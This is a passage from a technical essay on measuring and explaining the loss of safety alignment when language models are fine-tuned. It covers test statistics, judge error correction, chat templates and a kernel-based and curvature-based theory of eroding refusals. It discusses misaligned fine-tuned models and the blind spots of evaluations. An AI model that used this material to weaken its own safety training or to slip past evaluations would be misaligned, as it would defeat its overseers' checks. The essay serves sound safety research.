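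All these calculations assume that prompts are independent, but rewordings of the same question are not. Kaplan used six versions of each of 30 questions and found that the correlation between versions multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. In the worst case, the 180 prompts gave only as much information as 60 independent ones. Computing the interval by repeatedly resampling whole questions, each with all its versions and answers, accounts for this correlation.

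Very small test sets give imprecise estimates. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) acknowledges that, with its ten prompts, a refusal rate of 50% has a 95% interval from 24% to 76%. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 prompts for most tests but only 44 for emergent misalignment. With one answer per prompt, a misalignment rate of 10% on those 44 prompts would have a 95% interval of about 9 percentage points either way.

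A tester who finds no significant change should also report how large a change the test could have missed. Kaplan uses the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the 90% interval. If the measured change is −1 point with a standard error of 1.5, that interval runs from −3.5 to +1.5, and the tester can claim only that any change is probably no larger than 3.5 points in either direction.

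### Variation between training runs

More prompts can't remove the differences between training runs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured these differences for benign data in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They used LoRA to fine-tune two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on 14,624 examples from either Alpaca or Dolly, in versions without safety-related questions. They repeated each run with five seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data, which gave 150 saved models including those from a control experiment. They tested the models on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, and a version of Mistral trained for the purpose classified whether each answer complied.

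Fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score in every pairing of model and dataset, but the size of the increase varied between seeds. In the most extreme case, Llama after four epochs on Dolly scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Random sampling of answers explains part of that 9-point gap, because these tests ran at temperature 0.7. With 440 prompts, sampling alone would typically spread five results over at most about 5 points. The gap also overstates the usual variation because it was the widest of many.

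Results also varied between repeated tests of the same model, generally more after fine-tuning than before. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average harmfulness of the Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. In a smaller experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, harmfulness fell after fine-tuning, and Fraser and colleagues suspect that safeguards in OpenAI's fine-tuning service caused the drop.

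Fraser and colleagues describe their starting models as instruction-tuned, but the download links in the paper lead to the base versions. Their figures are therefore better evidence about noise than about how much safety training a model loses.

Newer results on the effect of the seed are mixed. Two of Kaplan's runs on harmful medical advice, identical except for the seed, lowered the share of aligned answers by 12.1 and 12.4 points. Two runs of one configuration in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* differed by 8 points on a harm score, though that test had few prompts and sampled answers. The seed effect probably depends on the model, data and settings, so researchers have to measure it in each study.

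Few studies run enough seeds to do this well. The 95% interval for the average extends about 2.5 standard deviations either way with three seeds, and about 1.2 with five. If the standard deviation between seeds is 3 points, three seeds determine the average to within 7.5 points and five to within 3.7. Many graphs, including those of Huang and colleagues, show one standard deviation over three seeds, which is much narrower than the 95% interval. Comparing methods requires repeated runs of each one, but *HARC* (2026), which proposes a way to make refusals more robust, reports three seeds for its own method and only one for each rival.

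Someone who only needs to decide whether to release one finished model can skip the extra training runs and spend the money on testing that model. The extra runs matter for claims about a dataset, a setting or a method.

### When the judge is wrong

Let $h$ be the true share of unsafe answers, $c$ the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

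$$p = c\,h + f(1-h).$$

If a judge misses 10% of unsafe answers and flags 5% of safe ones, a true unsafe rate of 2% gives a measured rate of $0.9 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 98\% = 6.7\%$. A true rate of 4% gives a measured rate of 8.4%. The measured rate rises by only about a quarter when the true rate doubles, because most of the flagged answers are false alarms in both cases.

Solving the equation for $h$ gives the correction:

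$$\hat{h} = \frac{p - f}{c - f}.$$

For the two measured rates, the formula gives $(6.7 - 5)/0.85 = 2\%$ and $(8.4 - 5)/0.85 = 4\%$. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

The catch is that nobody knows $c$ and $f$ exactly. The tester has to estimate them from answers that people have labelled, and Lee and colleagues include that uncertainty in the interval. In this notation, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

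$$\frac{1}{(c-f)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-h)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_{\text{safe}}} + h^2\,\frac{c(1-c)}{m_{\text{unsafe}}}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of test answers, and $m_{\text{safe}}$ and $m_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the numbers of human-labelled safe and unsafe answers. With 1,000 test answers and 200 labelled answers of each kind, the corrected 2% has an interval of about 3.9 points either way. That is too wide to distinguish 2% from 4%, or even from zero. Nearly four-fifths of the variance comes from the false-alarm rate. When harm is rare, most of the labelling effort should therefore go to safe answers. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling about ten answers of each kind first and using the results to divide the remaining labels.

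When two models are compared, the false alarms cancel if the judge makes the same errors on both. The measured change is then $(c-f)$ times the true one, here 1.7 points instead of 2. Kaplan argues on these grounds that a judge of drift needs only to be consistent, not perfect, and cites the zero differences when the same model is tested twice. But that check can't show that the judge treats the starting and fine-tuned models alike, because both samples come from one model.

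Fine-tuning changes the length, tone and format of answers, and any of these could change the judge's error rates. Suppose the true rate of harmful answers stays at 2%, but the new style raises the judge's false-alarm rate from 5% to 8%. The measured rate rises from 6.7% to 9.6%. A correction that still assumes a 5% false-alarm rate gives an estimate of 5.5%, so the tester would report that harm had nearly tripled when it had not changed.

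*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can happen with real data. It measures judge quality with Youden's $J$, which equals $c - f$ in this notation and is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When Mistral Large judged whether answers to biology questions were correct, its $J$ was 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. On those questions, applying the same correction to both models identified the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence. Gemma and Qwen differ more than a model and its fine-tuned version usually do, and the task wasn't about safety. Still, the only way to rule out the problem is to estimate $c$ and $f$ separately for each model.

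Safety judges make many errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited judges against 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy varied with the model that wrote the answers, although those answers came from deliberate attacks. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of 132 answers, and Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, matched it on 102. The sample deliberately included many answers on which judges disagreed, so they should match human labels more often on a typical sample.

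Judges' errors also differ by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. But in *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese safety questions, the judge PolyGuard disagreed with the reference labels on 94.6% of cases about violence and terrorism and only 32.1% of those about unethical content. Because errors vary this much, a bank that fine-tunes a model on loan decisions needs human labels for answers about loans.

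Running the judge twice doesn't reveal such errors, because it can make the same mistake both times. Kaplan's judge gave the same label on a second pass 98.5% of the time, but that agreement doesn't show the labels were correct.

### Lost alignment or lost ability

A fine-tuned model can fail a safety test because it has become willing to help with harm or because it no longer writes sensible answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found clear cases of the second kind when they fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on tasks that included ARC, a set of school science questions whose training answers are single letters. Some of the fine-tuned models then answered harmful requests with single characters, and Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. For the checkpoints with the best ARC accuracy, the measured harm rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7% in Qwen-3-4B and from 6.8% to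 35.8% in Qwen-3-8B, but much of that rise may be judge error.

A coherence check catches this problem. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a separate language model. They used GPT-2 and found that the measured harm rate rose with perplexity. Reading a few dozen answers also helps, because a person notices at once when every reply is the letter C. If the model will only ever choose between fixed options, the tester can rewrite the harmful requests as multiple-choice questions.

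Capability tests show whether the damage from fine-tuning is general. They should cover the fine-tuning task and at least one unrelated task. Guo and colleagues used science questions from the SciQ dataset as their control. Accuracy fell by only about 10% while refusals of harmful requests collapsed, so general forgetting is a poor explanation for the lost refusals. If accuracy had also collapsed, the drop in refusals alone would be weak evidence about alignment.

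Another control trains the model on different answers with the same procedure. Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions itself, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. The resulting model was far less harmful than one trained on the original answers, so the mechanics of fine-tuning caused little of the damage. This control also matters when only part of a dataset is suspect. Kaplan found that training on correct medical advice lowered refusals of harmful requests by 19 points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 31 points in Qwen3.5-9B with its reasoning switched off. A researcher who compared a model trained on bad advice with only the original model would attribute that loss to the bad advice too. Kaplan's test had only 35 harmful requests, so these figures are rough.

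Over-refusal tests measure how often the model refuses harmless requests. XSTest, a common choice, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. If fine-tuning raises refusals of harmful requests from 90% to 95% but refusals of harmless ones from 5% to 30%, the model has mostly become less useful. If both rates fall, it has become more willing to answer requests in general. If only the harmful-request rate falls, it has become worse at telling the two kinds apart. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only the unsafe half of XSTest, so their results can't distinguish these cases. *HARC* reports over-refusal and capability alongside safety, which makes its gains easier to interpret.

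Fine-tuning can leave a model unable to finish some answers, and these missing answers should be counted separately. After training on correct medical advice, Qwen3.5-9B ran out of tokens at least once on 30% of Kaplan's questions, while the original model almost never did. Kaplan discarded the unfinished attempts and asked again, and later tests suggested that this hid part of the change.

### What the template does to the score

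A chat model normally receives a question inside a template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins and may add a default system prompt. All of this is part of the prompt $x$, so changing it changes $S$ even when the parameters stay the same. Qi and colleagues showed this for the system prompt in their 2023 experiments.

The effect can be much larger after fine-tuning. When Guo and colleagues added a fixed refusal-style opening to a fine-tuned model's answers, the attack success rate fell by 50% without any further training. The requested format also affects the results. Kaplan reports that Dickson (2025) fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code and found that misaligned answers became twice as common when the prompt asked for structured data.

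The template of Qwen3.5-9B has a setting that turns reasoning on or off, and this setting greatly changed the measured effect of fine-tuning. Kaplan trained the model on medical advice, three-quarters of which was subtly harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the share of aligned answers to questions about self-interest was 1.2 points lower, which is within the noise. With reasoning off, it was 30.4 points lower, although each model's parameters were the same in both tests. In a separate experiment, 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to reduce the gap from 20.9 points to 4.7. A company that tests with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money would be releasing the model in a setting it hasn't tested.

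Testing the starting model with its original template and the fine-tuned model with a new one mixes the effect of training with the effect of the template. If the product needs a new template, the tester should run both models with both templates. Comparing the two models under the same template measures the effect of training, and comparing the two templates on the same model measures the effect of the template.

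### What a report must state

A report of an alignment change should give:

- the prompts, how many of them are independent, and whether any overlap with the training data;
- the system prompt, template, reasoning setting, temperature and length limit, and how the tester handled unfinished answers;
- the number of answers per prompt;
- the judge's version, instructions and cut-off, with its error rates on human-labelled answers from each model;
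- both models' scores, and the paired difference with a 95% interval;
- the smallest change the test could reliably detect and, if it found none, how large a change it could have missed;
- the training data and settings, the result for every seed, and the rule for choosing which saved model to test;
- changes in ability, coherence and refusals of harmless requests;
- which comparisons the tester planned before seeing the results.

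## How one gradient step changes the score

Since $S$ depends on the parameters, calculus gives the effect of a small step directly. A gradient step on the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ changes the parameters by $-\eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$, so the score changes by about

$$\Delta S \approx -\eta \, \nabla_\theta S \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}.$$

If the gradients of the training loss and the score $S$ have a positive dot product, a gradient step that lowers the loss also lowers $S$. *ASCENT* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates $\nabla_\theta S$ on harmful prompts by backpropagating a judge's score through the sampled answer to the model's parameters. It then weakens the parts of each training update that would lower safety.

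But a dot product over billions of parameters is a single number, so it doesn't show which tokens in the data cause $S$ to fall, or why the same data hurt one model more than another. Huang and colleagues investigate these questions by tracing the effect of the step from the parameters to the logits, then to the probabilities, and then to $S$.

### From the parameters to the logits

Suppose a company trains a model on a harmless prompt $u$, a tester later tries a harmful prompt $o$, and every answer is a single token. Real answers are longer, but the one-token case contains most of the ideas. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to refusals of harmless requests, considers only the first token for the same reason.

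Let $\pi_u$ and $\pi_o$ be the model's probabilities on the two prompts, and let $p_u$ be the share of each answer in the training data for $u$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is $\pi_u - p_u$, and the chain rule turns it into a step in the parameters:

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta \, (\nabla_\theta z_u)^\top (\pi_u - p_u).$$

The matrix $\nabla_\theta z_u$ has one row per token and one column per parameter. Each entry is the derivative of that token's logit with respect to that parameter.

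The same step also moves the logits on the harmful prompt:

$$\Delta z_o \approx \nabla_\theta z_o \, \Delta\theta = \eta \, K \, (p_u - \pi_u), \qquad K = \nabla_\theta z_o \, (\nabla_\theta z_u)^\top.$$

$K$ is the empirical neural tangent kernel. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ measures how much token $i$'s logit after the harmful prompt changes when training raises token $j$'s logit after the harmless prompt. The entry is large and positive if the two logits depend on the same parameters in the same way, near zero if they depend on unrelated parameters, and negative if raising one logit lowers the other.

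Huang and colleagues take this formula for the logits from *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025). Ren and Sutherland used it to track how learning one answer changes the probabilities of others. They also used it to give a possible explanation for one kind of hallucination, in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with phrases or facts from the training answer to a different question.

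*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) demonstrates the kernel's effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. One training step on an image of a 4 made the label "4" more likely for that image and for an image of a 9, which looks similar, but hardly changed the predictions for an image of a 0.

### From the logits to the score

If the logits after the harmful prompt change by small amounts $\Delta z_i$, the softmax changes the probability of token $i$ by

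$$\Delta \pi_i \approx \pi_i \Big( \Delta z_i - \sum_j \pi_j \, \Delta z_j \Big).$$

In matrix form this is $\Delta\pi \approx J \, \Delta z$, where $J = \mathrm{Diag}(\pi) - \pi\pi^\top$ is the softmax Jacobian. A token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average logit change, weighted by token probability.

The change in $S$ is the sum of $\Delta\pi_i$ over the aligned tokens. Let $a_+$ be the average logit change among aligned tokens, each weighted by its share of the aligned probability, and let $a_-$ be the same average for the other tokens. The average over all tokens is then $S a_+ + (1-S) a_-$, which gives

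$$\Delta S \approx S a_+ - S \big[ S a_+ + (1-S) a_- \big] = S(1-S)(a_+ - a_-).$$

Huang and colleagues write the two sets of weights as distributions. $\tilde\pi^+$ is the model's distribution given that the answer is aligned, and $\tilde\pi^-$ is its distribution given that the answer is not. Inserting the logit change gives the full chain for one token:

$$\Delta S \approx \eta \; S(1-S) \; (\tilde\pi^+ - \tilde\pi^-)^\top K \, (p_u - \pi_u).$$

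The difference $\tilde\pi^+ - \tilde\pi^-$ is the contrast vector. Since $S(1-S)$ is never negative, alignment falls to first order when

$$(\tilde\pi^+ - \tilde\pi^-)^\top K \, (p_u - \pi_u) < 0.$$

In words, a training step lowers $S$ if it raises the logits of non-aligned tokens more, on average, than those of aligned tokens.

The harmless question about how a lock works shows how this can happen. The training answer began with "Sure", and data minus model was +0.335 for "Sure", −0.245 for "Here" and −0.090 for "Sorry". Suppose that after some harmful prompt the model gives "Sorry" 90%, "Sure" 8% and "Here" 2%, and that only "Sorry" is aligned. The contrast vector is then −0.8 for "Sure", −0.2 for "Here" and +1 for "Sorry". If the kernel passes on one-fifth of the push on each token to the same token after the harmful prompt, the change is

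$$\Delta S \approx \eta \times 0.09 \times 0.2 \times (-0.268 + 0.049 - 0.090) \approx -0.0056\,\eta.$$

The training example is harmless, but it makes the model slightly less likely to refuse. It would have no effect if the kernel were zero, and would make refusal more likely if the kernel were negative. Whether harmless data damage alignment therefore depends heavily on the kernel between the two kinds of prompt.

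### Answers with many tokens

In a longer answer, a single token is rarely aligned or non-aligned on its own. "I" can begin "I can't help with that" or "I can show you how". Huang and colleagues handle this by giving each token the probability that the finished answer will be aligned if the model chooses that token. Bayes' rule then gives the contrast vector. In this invented example, the model is about to write its first token after a harmful prompt:

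| First token | Probability | Chance that the finished answer is aligned | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.46 |
| "Sure" | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.74 |
| "Sorry" | 0.2 | 1.0 | +0.28 |

"I" has a larger contrast than "Sorry", although "Sorry" is the safer opening, because "I" begins more of the aligned answers.

The change in $S$ adds up such terms over every position in the test answer and every position in the training answer:

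$$\Delta S \approx \eta \; \mathbb{E} \Big[ \sum_{m} \sum_{y_{<m}} \pi(y_{<m} \mid x_o) \; S_m (1-S_m) \sum_{l} (\tilde\pi_m^+ - \tilde\pi_m^-)^\top K_{m,l} \, (p_l - \pi_l) \Big].$$

The expectation is over test prompts $x_o$ and training examples. $S_m$ is the probability that the finished answer will be aligned, given the tokens $y_{<m}$ written so far. $K_{m,l}$ is the kernel between position $m$ in the test answer and position $l$ in the training answer, and $p_l$ is the distribution of next tokens in the data at position $l$.

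The prefix probability $\pi(y_{<m} \mid x_o)$ weights each possible beginning of an answer by how often the model would write it. If training changes what the model would write after a beginning it never produces, $S$ stays the same.

The factor $S_m(1-S_m)$ is a better explanation for why early tokens have more influence than the one Huang and colleagues suggest, which is that short prefixes are more probable. They connect their explanation to evidence that alignment depends mostly on the first few tokens. However, the probabilities of all possible prefixes at one position add up to 1, so every position gets the same total weight. The average of $S_m(1-S_m)$, weighted by the probability of each token, can never rise as an answer goes on, because each new token can only add information about how the answer will end. In the example above, $S$ is 0.71 before the first token, so the factor is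 0.206. After "Sorry" the outcome is settled and the factor is 0. It is 0.09 after "I" and 0.16 after "Sure", and the weighted average after one token is 0.093.

### The driving force and the rebound force

Huang and colleagues split the formula at the difference between data and model. For a single token, the two parts are

$$F_{\text{drive}} = (\tilde\pi^+ - \tilde\pi^-)^\top K \, p_u, \qquad F_{\text{rebound}} = -(\tilde\pi^+ - \tilde\pi^-)^\top K \, \pi_u,$$

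so that $\Delta S \approx \eta \, S(1-S)(F_{\text{drive}} + F_{\text{rebound}})$. The driving force depends on the answers in the training data. The rebound force depends on the model's present output distribution.

The forces are easiest to see with an identity kernel, which amounts to training and testing on the same prompt and moving the logits directly. The rebound force then becomes

$$F_{\text{rebound}} = -S \sum_i (\tilde\pi_i^+)^2 + (1-S) \sum_i (\tilde\pi_i^-)^2.$$

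The sum of squared probabilities measures how narrow a distribution is. It equals 1 if all the probability is on one token and $1/n$ if $n$ tokens share it equally.

Consider a model with four possible tokens. The aligned tokens have probabilities 0.72 and 0.18, and the others have 0.06 and 0.04, so $S$ is 0.9. Within each group, the shares are

$$\tilde\pi^+ = (0.8,\; 0.2,\; 0,\; 0), \qquad \tilde\pi^- = (0,\; 0,\; 0.6,\; 0.4).$$

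If the training data contain all four tokens equally often, the driving force is

$$F_{\text{drive}} = 0.25 \times (0.8 + 0.2 - 0.6 - 0.4) = 0.$$

The rebound force is

$$F_{\text{rebound}} = -0.9 \times (0.64 + 0.04) + 0.1 \times (0.36 + 0.16) = -0.56.$$

Multiplying by $S(1-S) = 0.09$ gives $\Delta S \approx -0.0504\,\eta$. If the two aligned tokens instead have probability 0.45 each, the sum of squares for the aligned group drops from 0.68 to 0.5. The rebound force is then −0.398, and the change is $-0.0358\,\eta$. The score falls 29% less, although the starting score and the data are the same.

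Huang and colleagues conclude that narrow aligned distributions are easier to reverse, and they recommend alignment data with varied answers. Their multi-stage experiments are consistent with this. The net change still depends on the data, as the other rows of this table show.

| Aligned tokens in the model | Training data | Driving force | Rebound force | Change in $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 and 0.18 | All four tokens equally | 0 | −0.56 | $-0.0504\,\eta$ |
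| 0.45 and 0.45 | All four tokens equally | 0 | −0.398 | $-0.0358\,\eta$ |
| 0.72 and 0.18 | Always the first aligned token | 0.80 | −0.56 | $+0.0216\,\eta$ |
| 0.45 and 0.45 | Always the first aligned token | 0.50 | −0.398 | $+0.0092\,\eta$ |
| 0.72 and 0.18 | Always the second aligned token | 0.20 | −0.56 | $-0.0324\,\eta$ |
| 0.72 and 0.18 | The model's own distribution | 0.56 | −0.56 | 0 |

Always training on the first aligned token helps the narrow model more than the even one, so narrowness isn't always a disadvantage.

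Training on the second aligned token lowers $S$ at first, even though every training answer is aligned. The step takes probability mostly from the model's usual aligned answer, and some of it goes to the non-aligned tokens. With repeated steps of size 0.5, $S$ drops from 0.9 to 0.888, is back above 0.9 after the fourth step and then climbs towards 1. A similar dip could occur when a developer trains a model to refuse in a new style, though a real model's kernel might prevent it.

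### Is the rebound a separate force?

Huang and colleagues describe the rebound force as internal resistance, or "distributional inertia". The algebra doesn't support the implication that an aligned model would drift back by itself, with the data adding a separate push.

If the training data match the model's own distribution, $p_u$ equals $\pi_u$ and the two forces cancel exactly for any kernel. The model then stays where it is, no matter how strongly aligned it is or how narrow its answers are. The rebound never acts alone, because it and the other force are two parts of a single pull towards the data.

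This prediction agrees with the control experiment by Fraser and colleagues, in which training a model on its own answers did far less damage than training it on the original answers. The agreement is only approximate because a finite sample of a model's answers never matches the model's distribution perfectly.

Data with a driving force of zero are not necessarily neutral, as the uniform data in the four-token example show. With an identity kernel, uniform data always give a driving force of zero, because the entries of the contrast vector add up to zero. But half of their answers are non-aligned, so a model that fitted them perfectly would end up with $S = 0.5$. The fall of $0.0504\,\eta$ is the first step towards that score. So even when the driving force is near zero, attributing the whole fall to the model's inertia leaves out the score that the data train the model towards.

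With an identity kernel, the rebound force equals the effect of training on uniform data, so it flattens the distribution. It doesn't push the model towards its state before alignment, because the formula doesn't include that state. With the shares in the example, the force reaches zero at $S = 0.43$, whether the model's score before alignment was 0.1 or 0.8. Explaining why models return to their old behaviour in particular therefore requires something more, either in the data or in the kernel.

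When the training and test prompts differ, switching to another dataset usually changes both forces. Huang and colleagues state that the training distribution enters only the driving force. That is true of the training answers' next-token frequencies, but $\pi_u$ is the model's distribution on the training prompts, and the kernel connects those prompts to the test prompts.

The decomposition is still useful because it identifies narrowness as something that can affect how quickly alignment is lost, and it separates what the data contain from what the model already does. It is weaker as a causal explanation based on two opposing forces.

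### Why a nearly perfect score moves slowly

Huang and colleagues infer from the rebound force that strongly aligned and strongly misaligned states are both more reversible. The force grows as $S$ approaches 1, but the factor $S(1-S)$ shrinks to zero. The next table varies only $S$, keeping the uniform data and the shares within each group from the four-token example. The last column shows the growth of the unsafe rate, $1 - S$, relative to its current value.

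| $S$ | $S(1-S)$ | Combined force | Change in $S$ | Relative growth of the unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.08 | $-0.0200\,\eta$ | $0.04\,\eta$ |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | −0.44 | $-0.0704\,\eta$ | $0.35\,\eta$ |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | −0.56 | $-0.0504\,\eta$ | $0.50\,\eta$ |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | −0.668 | $-0.0066\,\eta$ | $0.66\,\eta$ |
| 0.999 | 0.000999 | −0.679 | $-0.0007\,\eta$ | $0.68\,\eta$ |

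In percentage points, the score falls fastest when it is around 0.77. At 0.99 it falls about a tenth as fast, so the most strongly aligned model is the slowest to change by this measure. In relative terms, however, the unsafe rate grows fastest near $S = 1$. The log-odds, $\ln \frac{S}{1-S}$, also change fastest there, by $\eta$ times the combined force. The claim about reversibility therefore holds for the log-odds but not for $S$ itself, at least for a single step.

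The log-odds of a model that starts at $S = 0.999$ may fall considerably before an ordinary test detects any change. Going from 0.999 to 0.99 multiplies the unsafe answers by ten but lowers $S$ by less than one percentage point. A flat score early in training is therefore weak evidence that the data are safe.

The factor applies to each prompt separately, so the average score doesn't determine it. If a model refuses every harmful prompt with probability 0.9, the factor is 0.09 for every prompt. If a model always refuses 90% of the prompts and never refuses the rest, $S$ is still 0.9, but the factor is zero for every prompt and a small step doesn't change the score to first order. Early tests are therefore most sensitive when they use prompts that the model refuses only some of the time.

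### Other optimizers and other losses

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but Huang and colleagues used AdamW in their experiments, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. If we ignore momentum, this rescaling inserts a diagonal matrix $D$ into the kernel, which becomes $\nabla_\theta z_o \, D \, (\nabla_\theta z_u)^\top$. The rest of the chain stays the same, but a kernel computed for plain gradient descent could give the wrong size or even the wrong sign for the change. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) develops a version of the theory for Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based.

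LoRA also changes the kernel, because only trainable parameters contribute to it. A harmless dataset can therefore do different amounts of damage under LoRA and full fine-tuning, even with the same starting model and learning rate.

The split into two forces holds only for supervised fine-tuning, where the gradient with respect to the logits is the model's distribution minus the data's. The more general formula works for any loss if one replaces $\pi_l - p_l$ with that loss's own gradient with respect to the logits. Preference training such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) also lowers the probability of rejected answers. Ren and Sutherland describe a resulting "squeezing effect" to explain why running DPO for too long on a fixed set of answers makes even the preferred answers less likely. Huang and colleagues leave the extension to DPO and reinforcement learning for future work.

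### From one step to a training run

The formula for a single step uses only the kernel's current value. Ren notes that it holds even if the kernel later changes. Predicting a whole run is harder because every step changes the parameters, which the kernel depends on.

Ren and Sutherland therefore assume that the kernel is relatively stable. Its entries may grow or shrink, but the examples that most influence a given test prompt should stay roughly the same. Huang and colleagues make the same assumption. It is weaker than the older assumption that the kernel stays constant, which holds for extremely wide networks under suitable conditions.

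Ren tested the weaker assumption on the digit network. After roughly the first 30 passes through the data, the size of the kernel still changed a lot, but the ranking of which digits influenced which others was fairly stable. Ren measured size with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The condition for loss depends on whether an influence raises or lowers $S$, which this norm can't show because it is never negative.

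Language models provide better evidence. In 2022, Malladi and colleagues tested the kernel view on 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning often followed it when the task was phrased as predicting a missing word. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's kernel changes during fine-tuning, but its cosine similarity to the starting kernel can stay above 0.99. Cosine similarity compares the direction of two matrices and ignores their size, so it is a much stricter test than a ranking of norms.

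Even 0.99 may not be enough for benign data. If the contrast vector, the kernel and the training error combine to a value near zero, a small change in the kernel can flip that value's sign. The prediction is most reliable, but also least needed, for data that strongly affects alignment.

A training run may also leave this regime. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work mostly assumed that a model stays close enough to its pretrained weights for the regime to hold, and shows that a penalty for moving away from those weights can keep it there. Ordinary fine-tuning often has no such penalty.

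The formula also relies on a first-order approximation, which is less accurate for larger steps. In the four-token example with uniform data, the formula predicts that $S$ will fall by 0.00504 when $\eta = 0.1$, and the exact fall is 0.00513. With $\eta = 1$, it predicts a fall of 0.0504, but the exact fall is 0.0594, about 18% more. The gradient of the score also changes during training. Qi, Wang and colleagues found that the main directions of their safety gradient stayed similar for several steps and then gradually drifted, so their method recalculates them periodically.

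Huang and colleagues used learning rates between $2 \times 10^{-7}$ and $1 \times 10^{-6}$, which are 10 to 50 times smaller than the peak rate in OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning. A first-order theory works better for small steps, so these results leave open how well it describes a typical commercial run. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that its validity at industrial scale is unclear.

Nobody has compared the two forces with measured changes in a large model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the kernel has 10 billion entries for every pair of positions. Huang and colleagues call the forces intractable to measure at this scale and test only whether a model's behaviour fits the theory's qualitative predictions. A direct check looks feasible for one-token answers, such as the letters in a multiple-choice test, because each force is then a dot product of two gradients, which a program can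 compute without building the kernel.

The first-order formula is least informative when its prediction is close to zero, as it may be at the start of training on harmless data. Springer and colleagues show that second-order terms then dominate, so the curvature of the training loss can erode the model's alignment even though the first step looks safe.

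## How curvature turns parameter movement into lost alignment

In the theory of Springer and colleagues, the curvature of the alignment loss determines how much damage a given parameter change does, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path of training. A path that starts in a harmless direction can therefore turn towards the few directions that alignment depends on.

### The Fisher matrix and the local law

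If the starting model $\theta^*$ is ideal, the utility loss $\Delta u$ equals the expected KL divergence from the starting model to the fine-tuned one. That divergence is minus the average change in $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the starting model's own answers. For a small parameter change $\Delta\theta$, a Taylor expansion gives the average change as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)\big] \cdot \Delta\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^\top \, \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta^2 \log \pi_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)\big] \, \Delta\theta.$$

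The first term is zero. The probabilities of all answers always add up to 1, so any gain for one answer is a loss for others. The same fact makes the matrix in the second term equal to $-F$, where

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta^*}} \big[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta^*}(y \mid x) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)^\top \big]$$

is the Fisher information matrix. Changing the sign gives the local law:

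$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^\top F \, \Delta\theta.$$

$F$ has one row and one column for every parameter. Each eigenvector is a direction in parameter space, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ measures how strongly a move in that direction changes the model's answers. A move of length $\delta$ along the eigenvector lowers alignment by $\frac{1}{2}\lambda\delta^2$, so a move twice as long lowers it four times as much. A move of the same length in the opposite direction lowers it by the same amount.

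The simplest case has one parameter, a logit that sets the probability $q$ of refusing a single prompt. The Fisher matrix is then the single number $q(1-q)$, which is 0.09 for a model that refuses with probability 0.9. The local law is accurate only close to the starting model. If the logit falls by 0.2, the law gives a divergence of 0.0018, and the exact value is 0.0019. A drop of 1.79 lowers the refusal probability to 0.6, and the law then gives 0.14, while the exact value is 0.23.

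### Why a random update would be harmless

Springer and colleagues first calculate what would happen if fine-tuning moved the parameters in a random direction. Let $v$ be a random vector of length 1 in a space of $n$ parameters, and let the update be $\eta v$. No direction is special, so the average of $vv^\top$ is the identity matrix divided by $n$. Inserting this in the local law gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta u] \approx \frac{\eta^2}{2n}\, \mathrm{Tr}(F),$$

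where the trace $\mathrm{Tr}(F)$ is the sum of the eigenvalues. The damage depends on the average curvature over all directions, and that average is tiny if a few directions hold almost all the curvature.

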